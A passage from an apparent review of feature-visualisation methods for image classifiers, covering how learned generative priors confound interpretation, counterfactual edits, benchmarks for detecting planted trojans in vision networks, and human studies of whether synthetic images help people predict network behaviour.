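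Nguyen and colleagues called the result preliminary, didn't publish the images and couldn't fully interpret the patterns. The patterns may have been ears and backs, which people use to tell the species apart, or textures that mean nothing to a person. Still, the case establishes that a classifier can separate two classes well even when their logit images are nearly identical.

### The lawn mower argument

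The same paper gives an argument for synthetic images over photographs. With its unstated steps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. In a photograph of a lawn mower, the grass is present whether or not the unit responds to it.
2. A synthetic image starts with neither mower nor grass, and the search changes it only to raise the unit's activation.
3. Whatever the finished image contains is therefore there because it raised the activation.
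4. The finished image shows a mower on grass.

So the unit probably responds to grass as well as to mowers. Nguyen and colleagues say only that one can be more confident of this with a generated image than with a photograph.

An image made with a generator can include things that did not raise the classifier's activation. For example, grass can appear with a mower because the two appeared together in the generator's training photographs. If the search instead changes pixels one by one, it is plausible that everything in the image raised the activation.

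Some invented numbers make the problem concrete. Suppose 90% of the mowers that the prior produces stand on grass. Classifier A ignores grass and gives every mower the same probability. Classifier B gives a mower a probability of 0.9 with grass and 0.3 without. A perfect sampler weights each kind of image by the classifier's probability, so the share of B's samples with grass is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.9}{0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.3}=96.4\%$$

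For A, it stays at 90%. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a prior in which only half of the mowers are on grass.

| Share of samples with grass | Prior with 90% grass | Prior with 50% grass |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 90% | 50% |
| Classifier B | 96.4% | 75% |
| Classifier B, with its probability cubed | 99.6% | 96.4% |

B prefers grass three to one, yet a single picture of a mower on grass is only 1.07 times as likely under B as under A. Typically, about 100 independent samples would be needed to favour B by 20 to 1. Cubing the classifier's term, which means a guidance strength of 3, leaves 90% of A's mowers on grass and cuts the number of samples needed to about 34. Greater strength therefore helps with the diagnosis but reduces variety, as only one in 244 of B's mowers would be on anything but grass, compared with one in 28 before. A more balanced prior helps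 even more, with about 23 samples being enough at the ordinary strength.

These figures assume that the images are sampled. The 2016 method instead searches for a single best image, and with this prior it could easily return a mower on grass for both classifiers.

One reviewer of the paper by Nguyen and colleagues asked what the generated images show that the photographs that most excite a unit do not. The paper's main answer is the lawn mower argument, which is weak when the prior is learned. Another reviewer objected that the most effective input may reveal little about a unit, citing a grasshopper's auditory neuron that responds most to sounds unlike any in the insect's surroundings.

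### Fences without a generator

The argument works better when the prior contains no information about the objects. In *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, Carloni (2025) maximised the class outputs of Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier, starting from random noise. The only priors were total variation, jitter and clipping. The "llama" image contained the diamond mesh of a metal fence, and fence patterns also appeared for "zebra". Fingers and hands appeared in the images for "hammer", "nail" and "screw", and cutlery and glasses in the one for "plate".

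A rule that favours smooth patches contains no information about fences, so the mesh must have come from the classifier. A viewer still has to recognise it as a fence, and could conceivably mistake a regular gradient artefact for mesh, but would be unlikely to mistake one for fingers. Carloni accepts that such images can't prove what a unit has learned, and relies on common sense to separate the animal from its surroundings. He found that common sense fails for medical scans, where a viewer may not know what belongs to the disease.

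The image also doesn't show which classes the fence helps to distinguish, or how much it adds to the score. The fence appears for zebras too, so it may raise both the llama and zebra logits. In that case, it would help to separate zoo animals from sofas but not llamas from zebras.

*Probing the Probes* supports a similar observation with a separate test. It examines probes, small classifiers that detect a concept such as "car" from the activations of a ResNet-50. Images made without a learned generator showed roads for "car", water for "boat" and grass for "horse". To test whether the probes used this context, the researchers collected pictures that a probe had wrongly classified as containing its concept, and trained a second probe to detect those pictures. The second probe was trained without any examples of the concept, yet it was right 74% of the time on average over 148 concepts, compared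 with 81% for the original. When the researchers removed the second probe's direction from the "car" probe, the roads and vegetation in its image faded. This suggests that the context in these images corresponds to something the probes use.

### A baseline from the prior alone

Most researchers keep the learned prior and try to measure how much it contributes to the samples. One way is to divide the odds of a feature in the samples by its odds in the prior. In the grass example, the odds of grass are 27 to 1 in classifier B's samples and 9 to 1 in the prior, so the result is 3, which is B's preference for grass. At guidance strength $\beta$, the same division gives $3^\beta$.

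The right baseline is the prior's images of mowers, not all of its images. Grass may be rare in the prior as a whole, in which case even classifier A's samples would seem to contain too much of it. But a person or a second classifier has to pick out the mower images, and a second classifier that itself prefers grass would distort the baseline.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, ran a baseline of this kind for edited photographs. Their method, DiME, aims to reverse a classifier's prediction with a small change to the image. It adds noise to a photograph of a face, then removes the noise with guidance from the classifier, which in this case predicted whether the person was smiling or young. The guided edits reversed the prediction in 97.9% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the diffusion model removed the noise without guidance. The prior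 alone therefore accounts for few of the reversals. However, an edit that reverses the prediction can change a photograph in many ways, and the baseline doesn't show which visible changes come from the prior and which come from the classifier.

Experiments by Väth and colleagues suggest that the prior accounts for a large part of the visible changes. They used LPIPS to measure how much each edited photograph differed from the original. Without help from a robust classifier, the average distance was 0.25 for ConvNeXt, 0.28 for AlexNet and 0.22 for an AlexNet with random weights. Adding noise and removing it again changes a picture considerably whatever the classifier is, so comparing the edited version with the original overstates the classifier's contribution. The comparison should be with an unguided edit that starts from the same noise.

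Even that comparison assumes that the influences of the classifier and the diffusion model simply add up. If the classifier's gradient pushes a shape towards a mower and the diffusion model then adds grass underneath, the grass will appear only in the guided picture, although the gradient never pushed towards grass.

### Several classifiers under one prior

Running two classifiers with the same generator, settings and starting noise also holds the prior's contribution constant. If only one produces images with fences, the difference must come from the classifiers.

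In 2022, Augustin and colleagues compared image edits made for three ImageNet classifiers. Edits toward "granny smith", a kind of apple, contained text for a robust ResNet-50 but not for a Swin transformer or ConvNeXt. The text presumably resembled the labels and signs in photographs of fruit. The Swin transformer and ConvNeXt had first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which might have weakened the association between the apple and text, but the researchers didn't test this. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021) also compares edits across classifiers, using two smile classifiers, one with a deliberate gender bias, and a generator that never trained on the biased data.

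Features that all the classifiers share are harder to interpret. In the 2022 comparison, flowers raised all three networks' scores for "bee", and tiger faces raised their scores for "tiger cat", to varying degrees. The networks may all have learned to associate flowers with bees, or the flowers may come from the prior. The flowers in the Swin transformer's edits could also have come from the robust network, whose gradient helped to guide them. The training data provide independent evidence that the classifiers learned to associate tiger faces with "tiger cat", because the photographs with that label include actual tigers.

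A difference between two classifiers' images can also mislead. If both networks rely on fences equally but one gives more extreme probabilities, its gradient is larger, so the same settings guide sampling more strongly. Its images would then show more fences.

### Images on which classifiers disagree

A sampler can also look for the differences directly. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, search for an image to which classifier $f$ gives a high probability for a class and classifier $g$ a low one:

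$$\max_x\; p_f(y=c\,|\,x)-p_g(y=c\,|\,x)$$

The program starts from the image that Stable Diffusion generates for "a photograph of a" followed by the class name, which also serves as a baseline. It runs the whole denoising process and feeds the finished image to both classifiers, so it doesn't need to estimate the clean image. It then adjusts the starting noise and the text embeddings 15 times. To discourage invisible changes, it averages the gradient over 16 slightly noisy crops of the image.

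When $f$ was a robust vision transformer and $g$ an ordinary one, objects kept their shapes but became smooth and cartoon-like. The ordinary network's probability for the class fell to zero while the robust one's rose. Swapping the two networks gave richer textures and altered shapes. These results agree with earlier evidence that robust networks rely more on shape.

The most useful result came from using CLIP as a classifier, which means choosing the class whose name best matches the image. Compared with ConvNeXt, it accepted:

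- waffles as "waffle iron"
- stone arch bridges as "steel arch bridge"
- a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon"
- the words "space bar" in front of a starry background as "space bar"

CLIP seems to respond to parts of the name. Replacing ConvNeXt with a vision transformer as $g$ hardly changed the pictures, so the errors come from CLIP. Real photographs rule out Stable Diffusion as the cause, although it has its own CLIP text encoder and might easily produce such mix-ups. A search of a large web collection found many bridges and spoons that CLIP misclassified in the same way, though only a few examples for "space bar". In ImageNet's test photographs, CLIP labels 14% of viaducts as steel arch bridges.

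Disagreement doesn't show which classifier is right. For "goblet", the search found empty wine glasses, which ConvNeXt called goblets and a vision transformer called red wine, and both were wrong. The search also can't find features on which the classifiers agree. If both networks use fences to recognise llamas, adding a fence raises both probabilities, which doesn't help the search make the networks disagree.

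### Minimal edits of a real photograph

The definition of a decision feature compares two images that differ in one property. A counterfactual image comes closest to this. It is an edited version of a real photograph that changes the classifier's verdict while altering as little as possible. DiG-IN looks for one by maximising

$$\log p(y=c\,|\,x)-d(x,\hat x)$$

where $\hat x$ is the original photograph and $d$ penalises changes outside the object.

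Before the classifier is used, the program replaces the original class name in a caption with the target's, and Stable Diffusion redraws the object to match. In two examples, a hound was changed into a redbone, another breed of hound, and a cabbage into a cauliflower. The classifier gave the target class probabilities of only 0.00 and 0.02 in the redrawn pictures, and 0.99 in both after optimisation. The new caption could have supplied much of the target's appearance, so the changes between the redrawn picture and the final one are better evidence about the classifier than the changes between the photograph and the final one.

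Thirty volunteers compared these DiG-IN edits with those of the 2022 method. They preferred DiG-IN's in 59.5% of cases and the older method's in 18.1%, and rated 76.0% of DiG-IN's edits realistic, compared with 40.4% of the older method's. The study excluded pairs in which either method failed to reach a probability of 0.8. Realistic edits may also not be faithful to what the classifier uses, since a good text-to-image model could do well in this comparison with very little input from the classifier.

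Augustin and colleagues came closer to the definition by protecting the object and editing the background. They chose hidden units of a ResNet-50 that people had labelled spurious, and raised or lowered each unit's activation in a photograph. Raising the activation added sand for "fiddler crab" and dry grass for "prairie chicken", and lowering it removed them. The animals hardly changed, but the class probability changed dramatically. In a heatmap of the edited images, 77–86% of the activation was outside the object for four spurious units, compared with 31–50% for four units that people had linked to the object. The method inflates these percentages because it can raise a unit's activation only by changing the background.

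They also tested whether a background alone could determine the classifier's answer. Starting from pictures of a fireboat and an alligator, they increased the network's features along a direction associated with "great white shark". The water changed and the classifier's answer became "great white shark", even though the boat and the alligator were still clearly visible and nothing resembling a shark had appeared. This is strong evidence that the water is a harmful spurious feature, although the edit may also have made changes too faint to see.

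Such clean edits are rare. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), a good counterfactual should make a visible change that is not an adversarial pattern and ideally involves a single concept. These aims conflict, and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports that fast methods often make changes that are too weak to see, or alter hair colour and gender together. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute many unintended changes to methods that ignore which features merely occur together. The prior can also add its own associations. Farid and colleagues warn that social biases in a diffusion model may appear in its counterfactuals and mislead people about the classifier.

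Counting how many attributes of a face an edit changes doesn't solve the problem. Researchers often prefer the method that changes the fewest attributes, but a method that correctly exposes a classifier's spurious features has to change more, as Jeanneret and colleagues point out. They propose checking whether attributes change together in the edits as often as they occur together in the dataset. DiME clearly beat an older method on the usual count (3.7 altered attributes against 4.6), but the two were nearly equal on the new measure (2.30 against 2.36, where lower is also better). The new measure is also flawed, because it takes the dataset as its standard. If a classifier has learned to ignore hair colour, a faithful edit should leave the hair unchanged, but the measure would count that as an error.

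When hair colour and gender change together, we can't tell which change raised the score. Changing them separately and recording the score each time would show this. But if the prior learned from photographs in which few men are blond, it will tend to turn a blond man into a woman, so it is unlikely to produce an image of a man in which only the hair has changed to blond.

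## Tests against known answers

If researchers know in advance what a classifier responds to, they can check whether the generated images show it. They can train the classifier on photographs altered in an obvious way, or plant a false association, such as one between forks and cicadas, and ask people to find it. When nobody knows what the classifier responds to, people can use the images to predict its responses to new photographs, and then check those predictions.

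### Classifiers trained on altered photographs

Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know how much of the realism of their 2016 images came from the generator. They trained three new classifiers, each with 1,000 classes of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. For the first classifier, they altered the photographs by cutting each into quarters and reassembling them in random order. For the second they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. They then ran DGN-AM, their search over a generator's codes, on all three classifiers with one unchanged generator.

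The images for ordinary classes often showed whole objects with natural colours and sharp detail, while those for altered classes showed objects in pieces, swapped colours or washed-out detail. The same generator produced all the images, so these differences came from the classifiers. The class gradient was evidently strong enough to make the generator produce images unlike its training photographs.

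This doesn't settle where the whole objects in the ordinary images came from. Each network was trained to distinguish intact photographs from altered ones, so the first one had to learn how the parts of a picture fit together. An ordinary classifier isn't trained on that task, and its images could show whole objects even if its output didn't depend on how the parts were arranged. A more direct test would train a network only on photographs cut into quarters and put in random order, so that training didn't favor any arrangement. If its images still showed whole objects, the generator would have supplied the structure.

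Nguyen and colleagues judged the images by eye, knowing which class each came from, and reported no counts. A blind test would have taken little effort. If a rater had sorted 20 images into "ordinary" and "altered", the chance of getting at least 15 right by guessing would have been only 2%.

### Buses seen from the side of the frame

Some of the 2016 images looked odd even for ordinary classes. A school bus appeared at the edge of the frame, and many dogs appeared as patches of fur without four legs. The search may have failed, or the classifier may have learned from photographs that looked like this.

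Nguyen and colleagues split each of five such classes in two, moving every photograph with a standard, complete view of the object (a "canonical" view) into a new class. They added modified copies to bring each of the ten resulting classes up to about 1,300 images, then trained a network on all 1,005 classes. For the new classes, DGN-AM produced a whole bus with wheels and windows, a standing terrier, and a tabby cat standing and facing the viewer. For the original classes, which kept the remaining photographs, it produced much the same odd images as before.

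The share of canonical views in the original classes fits this result.

| Images usually not canonical | Canonical photographs | Images often canonical | Canonical photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 2% | Joystick | 19% |
| Tabby cat | 3% | Lipstick | 29% |
| Irish terrier | 4% | Table lamp | 31% |
| Hartebeest | 6% | Beacon | 39% |
| Cup | 18% | Brambling | 49% |

The experiment rules out the explanation that the generator can't draw a whole bus. It is weaker evidence that the share of canonical views determines what the images show, because only ten classes were counted, and cups and joysticks fall on opposite sides of the table despite having almost the same share. The new bus class also came from only 26 original photographs (2% of 1,300). As in the previous experiment, the network was trained to separate the two kinds of view, so its training favored learning pose in a way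 that the original classifier's did not.

### Classifiers that had learned badly

Nguyen and colleagues also varied how well the classifier had learned. They trained one network on 10% of ImageNet and another on 25%, until both classified their training photographs perfectly. On new photographs, they were right 20.2% and 31.5% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a network trained on the full collection. With the same generator, the images from the two weaker networks looked worse, so image quality depends on the classifier.

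The images were still recognisable even though the network misclassified four out of five new photographs, so a good image is not a sign that a classifier recognises the object reliably. Within a single network, too, the classes with the lowest accuracy had images as good as those with the highest. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to pairs of nearly identical classes, such as the two ImageNet classes for sunglasses.

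They also followed one network through training. Early on, the images for "swimming trunks" showed people against blue ocean, and by about 300,000 training steps they showed the garment itself. This would be a useful way to watch a spurious feature disappear, but they did not check the result, for example by testing the early network on photographs of people in the sea without trunks.

### A video classifier that ignored the order of frames

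Nguyen and colleagues generated videos for a version of LRCN, a classifier that recognises 101 human activities. It applies a convolutional network to each frame and then a recurrent network that processes the frames in sequence. They generated one 160-frame video for each activity. The individual frames were plausible but didn't follow smoothly from each other, which suggested that the classifier did not use their order. To test this, they shuffled the frames of a real video, and the classification did not change substantially.

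This is the most convincing of the 2016 tests, because the images led to a prediction about real inputs that could have turned out wrong. It is also the least documented, because the paper doesn't report accuracy before and after shuffling. The jumpy frames were only a hint that the classifier ignored frame order. The generator produces each frame separately and nothing favors smooth motion, so a classifier that gave some weight to order might also have produced jumpy videos.

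### Planting a trigger

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, turned this kind of test into a benchmark. They planted 12 false associations, known as trojans, in a ResNet-50. Each links a trigger, such as a fork, to an unrelated class, such as "cicada". To plant them, they altered a small part of the ImageNet training data and trained the network on it for two more passes. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

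| Kind of trigger | What the researchers changed | Examples | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Pasted a small picture into 1 in 3,000 images and changed the label | Smiley face → bullfrog; strawberry on a red wolf → goose | 92–98% |
| Style | Redrew 1 in 3,000 images in a given style and changed the label | Elephant skin → ice cream; jellybeans on a piggy bank → ruler | 82–100% |
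| Natural feature | Changed the label of about 1 in 1,500 images that already contained the object | Fork → cicada; sandwich → mobile phone | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style triggers worked in any photograph. The others worked only in photographs of one class. The strawberry, for example, affected photographs of red wolves but was meant to have no effect on photographs of other animals.

The benchmark is well suited to separating what the classifier has learned from what the prior has learned. A generator trained on ordinary photographs is unlikely to draw forks with cicadas, so if a method that targets "cicada" produces a fork, the fork almost certainly comes from the classifier. A fence in an image of a llama is harder to attribute, because both networks could have learned the association from the same photographs.

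### Which methods found the triggers

Casper and colleagues compared nine methods. Six used no learned generator. They included four forms of feature visualisation, which differed in how they represented the image and in whether they targeted the class output or hidden units that contribute to it. The other three relied on BigGAN:

- One adjusts the generator's internal activations until it draws a patch that changes the network's answer to the target class when pasted into other photographs.
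- Another retrains the generator itself, so that it produces a whole range of such patches.
- SNAFUE starts from generated patches and looks for real ones that the network represents in a similar way.

For each trigger, every method produced 100 images, or 100 real patches in SNAFUE's case, and the researchers kept the ten that best met that method's objective. They then asked 1,000 people to pick the trigger from eight options. A separate group of 100 people saw each method's output, and a tenth group saw the output of all nine. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

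No single method helped people succeed more than 50% of the time on average. The three methods that used BigGAN were among the best. So was a method without a learned generator, which targeted the class output and represented the image with a small pattern-generating network. Visualising hidden units worked less well than visualising the class output. The group that saw all nine sets of images did best overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. Casper and colleagues suggest that each method imposes its own prior, so one method may reveal a trigger that another misses.

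None of the methods reliably revealed the style triggers. These triggers changed the network's answer at least 82% of the time, far more often than the natural ones, so weak associations don't explain the failure. A style affects a whole picture, so it is hard to show in a small patch, and it may be hard to recognise even when an image contains it.

The benchmark is in some ways easier than finding an unknown fault. Planted associations tend to be unusually strong, and people had to pick the trigger from a list rather than name it. The benchmark also has only twelve triggers, and the results may depend on the wrong options in the list. More importantly for samplers such as the PPGN, the generator methods searched for something that makes the network classify *other* pictures as cicadas. A PPGN that targets "cicada" searches for any image with a high cicada score. It would probably draw a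 cicada rather than the trigger, since the network still recognises real cicadas.

### From generated patches to real ones

A generated patch that shows a fork may affect the network through an adversarial pattern rather than the fork. SNAFUE addresses this by using real photographs. It searches 265,457 natural patches for those whose features in the network are closest to those of the generated patches, discards any that the network already associates with the target class, and keeps the ten that most raise the target's probability when pasted into other photographs.

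Casper and colleagues first tested SNAFUE on nine cases in which earlier researchers had found, partly by hand, that pasting one object into a photograph makes a network misclassify it. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine, usually with features similar to the known ones. They then ran 5,000 searches on a ResNet-18, each with a pair of easily confused classes. In 963 of these, the best patch changed the network's answer to the target class in at least half of the test photographs. Among the faults that nobody had planted, a patch showing a cat could make the network label an envelope a "carton", and one showing a young child could make it label a tandem bicycle a "tricycle".

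The method worked much worse for unrelated classes. In 100 searches that paired clothing with traffic objects, only one of 1,000 real patches succeeded on at least half of the photographs, although the generated patches usually did. Some of what made the generated patches work was therefore missing from the real patches that most resembled them, so a generated patch's visible content may not fully explain its effect on the classifier.

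### The 2024 competition

A public competition followed, which Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. Its first challenge was to beat the best earlier result, in which people identified 49% of the triggers. A team led by Jieun Yun set a new record with RFLA-Gen2, an improved version of the method that retrains BigGAN.

The second challenge was to identify four secret triggers by any means. All four were natural objects: a spoon for "lawn mower", a carrot for "drum", a chair for "coho salmon" and a potted plant for "punching bag".

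| Entry | Source of the images or words | Secret triggers found | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Retrained BigGAN | 4 | – |
| TextCAVs | Words only, no images | 4 | – |
| FEUD | Gradient search, refined by a diffusion model | 3 | Basket for carrot |
| Prototype Generation | Pixel search with very weak priors | 3 | Christmas tree for potted plant |
| SNAFUE | Real patches chosen with the help of BigGAN | 1 | Barrel, white dog, boxing gloves |

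FEUD was the only entry with a diffusion model. It uses gradients to search for a rough trigger, has CLIP describe it in words, and then gives the image and description to the diffusion model. Casper and colleagues judged its images the most realistic, but it found no more secret triggers than Prototype Generation, which uses a weak prior to avoid sensible-looking artefacts. If CLIP misdescribes the rough trigger, FEUD's diffusion model may turn the mistake into a convincing picture.

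The two entries that found all four triggers also both compared the altered network with a clean one. TextCAVs ranks concepts by how much more sensitive the altered network is to them, and RFLA-Gen2 uses differences in the two networks' predictions. This fits the earlier argument for running several classifiers under one prior, but someone inspecting a real classifier seldom has a version without the fault.

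When Prototype Generation maximised only the class logit, the natural features of the class tended to displace the trigger, a problem that a PPGN would also face. Changing the objective and adding a reward for variety did not remove this tendency. So even without a strong prior, an image that maximises a class score can miss a feature that changes the classifier's prediction.

Across the 2023 benchmark and the competition, at least one method helped people find each of the patch and natural-feature triggers, but the style triggers remained hard to find.

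### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

Studies with planted triggers test whether people can find one particular fault. Other studies test whether the images give people a good enough general understanding of a unit to predict its response.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people two photographs, one from the top of a hidden GoogLeNet unit's activation range and one from the bottom, and asked which one strongly activated the unit. For reference, participants also saw nine images that excite the unit and nine that inhibit it. These were either real photographs or synthetic images made with the hand-designed rules of *Feature Visualization*.

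The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Assuming they had a 50% chance of being right when they didn't know the answer, they knew it in 64% of trials with synthetic images and 84% with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs, and nearly four seconds faster when they answered correctly. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 72% right for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. When people saw only one image that excites the unit, the figures were 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than lay people, and accuracy was not significantly different for units that earlier researchers had picked as especially easy to interpret.

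One objection is that the test favours photographs, because the two images to be judged are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network treats natural images. That is a fair answer for everyday use, but it doesn't address the main advantage claimed for synthetic images. Their proponents say they can reveal responses to things no available photograph contains, and the planted-trigger benchmark tests whether they do.

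### Predicting the effect of covering something up

The lawn mower argument relies on another claimed advantage of synthetic images, that they isolate the cause of a response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. People had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to grass should expect covering the grass to reduce its activation.

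The researchers recruited 323 online workers and assigned 50 to each of five conditions in the main experiment.

| What people saw first | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the most important part | 66–67% |
| No images | 60% |

All the images helped only slightly, and the synthetic ones had no advantage. A rule that needs no images, choosing the version in which the main object is still visible, was right 63% of the time. The two first authors took the test and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the online workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

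The square used in the task has a fixed size and may not cover the feature that matters. People did better when the two versions of a photograph differed more in activation, but for some photographs the difference was small. The comparison between synthetic images and photographs is still fair, because both groups answered the same questions. It does not support the idea that hand-regularised images identify causes better than photographs.

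### More networks and harder questions

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first task on a much larger scale, with nine networks, 767 units and more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. With photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Synthetic images helped less than photographs wherever the researchers compared them. Synthetic images from an adversarially robust ResNet-50 were clearly more useful than those from the ordinary one, but photographs were still far better. Newer and larger networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet.

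They then asked slightly harder questions about two of the networks. They replaced the most extreme photographs in the collection with ones near the 99th percentile of the unit's activation and similarly less extreme ones at the low end. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs and fell close to the 50% expected by chance with synthetic images. The harder photographs came from the same smooth distribution of activations, so a sudden change in the unit's behaviour probably doesn't explain the drop. People had apparently learned what kind of image activates the unit most, but little about how it responds to other images. Searching for the maximum makes this problem more likely, and a sampler that also produces images with weaker activations, as EnergyDPS can, might reduce it.

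### Better images without a learned generator

Nearly all of these prediction results concern one way of making synthetic images, and better images can help more. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACO, which splits an image into waves of different frequencies and fixes the strength of each wave at the average for natural photographs. The search then changes only how the waves line up. The prior therefore contains no information about objects.

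A test of MACO images used the covering task with 174 participants and three networks, this time for class outputs. People who saw MACO images predicted the network's response significantly better than people who saw images made with the older method. The older images gave no significant advantage over seeing none. No group saw photographs, so it is unknown whether MACO images would help as much. *Sparks of Explainability (2025)*, a later account of the same experiment, adds that single units may be the wrong thing to test and suggests repeating the experiment with directions in a network's activations.

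*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) generates images that produce internal activations in the network similar to those produced by real photographs. In a study, 58 people rated how well images fitted a class name or a set of photographs, and described other images in their own words. VITAL clearly beat MACO and the other methods on all three tasks, and also did best in a repeat of an earlier two-choice test.

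Such ratings are higher for images that people recognise. For a class output, VITAL takes its reference activations from photographs of that class, so it can produce a recognisable bus partly because those activations come from photographs of buses. A high rating means that people can recognise the class in the image, but the image may not show what the classifier uses to recognise that class.

### How far the results carry over to learned priors

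None of the prediction studies above used a GAN or a diffusion model. Fel and colleagues excluded such methods from their automatic comparison because a learned prior makes images look natural regardless of which network is being studied. Some of the results could still apply to these methods, but there are reasons both for and against expecting this.

A learned prior would probably reduce the disadvantage of synthetic images. People found the older images tiring and hard to interpret, and a diffusion model produces images that look more like photographs. MACO's success also suggests that the disadvantage comes partly from the method used to generate the images.

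A learned prior may put grass under every mower, even when the grass is irrelevant to the classifier. If all nine generated mowers stand on grass, a viewer will reasonably conclude that the grass matters to the classifier. Photographs can contain irrelevant grass too, but nine photographs of mowers usually have different backgrounds, so a viewer can look for what they share. Images from a sampler with little variety could therefore be less informative than photographs, even if each one looked just as real.

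Learned priors can also succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose the target is the class "llama" and the generator draws a perfect llama. A viewer can tell the class from the image and will guess that covering the animal's head changes the classifier's output more than covering the sky. The guess will often be right, but the useful information was the name of the class. This problem affects class outputs more than hidden units, which have no names.

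### Recent work with diffusion priors

Recent studies of images from diffusion models mostly do not test whether the images help people make predictions. Zhou and colleagues asked raters whether a set of images had a clear common theme, and *DEXTER* mainly counted how often the classifier accepted the images. *Structured Visual Landscape (2026)* uses a diffusion model to edit images so that they excite or suppress a network unit or a region of the human brain. It checks whether the activation moves in the intended direction, but does not have anyone make predictions from the images. For brain regions, the activation comes from a model of the brain's response. A second such model showed comparable trends, which makes it less likely that the edits exploit the quirks of one model.

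*Deep Dreams Are Made of This (2026)*, which visualises features inside diffusion models, relies on side-by-side inspection on the grounds that the field has no accepted measure of human interpretability. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis (2026)* gave people a more demanding prediction task that used only photographs. Its 21 initial participants studied five images that strongly activate an SAE feature, then estimated how active the feature would be in each of 16 parts of ten other images. They took 25 minutes on average to do this for two features, which helps explain why such studies are rare.

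The same task would work with images from a diffusion prior. For class outputs, it would need one group that sees photographs and another that sees only the class name. If a generated image of a llama helps people no more than the word "llama" does, they have learned nothing new about the classifier from the image.

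## What a natural-image prior hides

A learned prior can add content that does not come from the classifier, and it can also leave out patterns the classifier relies on. A good image prior allows only plausible images, but a classifier's training does not limit it to patterns that people find plausible or even notice. If the classifier relies on other patterns, samples guided by the prior may not show them.

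A natural-image prior can hide what a classifier has learned in two ways. First, it excludes images that score highly but don't resemble photographs, such as fooling images. Second, the classifier may respond to patterns that occur in ordinary photographs but are too faint for people to see. A perfect prior would reproduce these patterns, but a viewer would still attribute a high "llama" score to visible features such as the animal's ears.

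### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that adversarial perturbations work because classifiers learn "non-robust features". These patterns predict the class of a photograph, but tiny changes can reverse them and people can't make sense of them.

They tested this with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training photograph slightly so that a trained classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with pictures of dogs called "cat" or "ship". They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. When the wrong classes were picked at random, the new classifier was right 63% of the time, compared with 95% after normal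 training and 10% by guessing. It was still right 44% of the time in a harder version, where all photographs of a class received the same wrong label, so the visible content pointed to the wrong answer.

Invisible patterns can therefore be enough to recognise many photographs. The experiment doesn't show how much an ordinary classifier relies on them when the dog is also in plain view. But it suggests that methods for cleaning up a classifier's gradient, which treat invisible changes as a nuisance, may remove some of what the classifier uses to recognise the class.

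Later papers disagree about what these patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that they are much less useful for learning without labels, and questions whether they should be called features. That matters little here, since most classifiers learn with labels. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of recognisable ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a natural-looking sample would at least contain the relevant part. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds a category, "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights and don't use features of the data. Hiding a bug does little harm if one only wants to know how the classifier handles photographs. But when a prior suppresses an invisible change, the resulting picture doesn't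 show whether that change was a bug or a predictive feature.

### Images that a network treats as equal

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers of photographs in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A metamer is an image that differs from a given photograph but produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer. To make one, they started from noise and adjusted the pixels until the activations matched, and they checked that the network assigned both images to the same class.

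People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They usually recognised metamers from early layers, but their accuracy on those from the late layers of ordinary networks was often near chance, roughly 6%. Metamers from adversarially robust networks were easier to recognise. Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too, which means that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network.

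A late layer can treat images that don't look like photographs as equivalent to a photograph of a llama. A natural-image prior would hide this by admitting only images that look like photographs. A viewer would see a series of llamas and could conclude that the network represents llamas much as people do.

### What generators cannot draw

Real generators also fail to produce many plausible images. DGN-AM generated poor animal faces. The PPGN failed to generate giraffes, which are not among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so its prior was too narrow. The prior was also too loose, because some of the PPGN's images were still fooling images.

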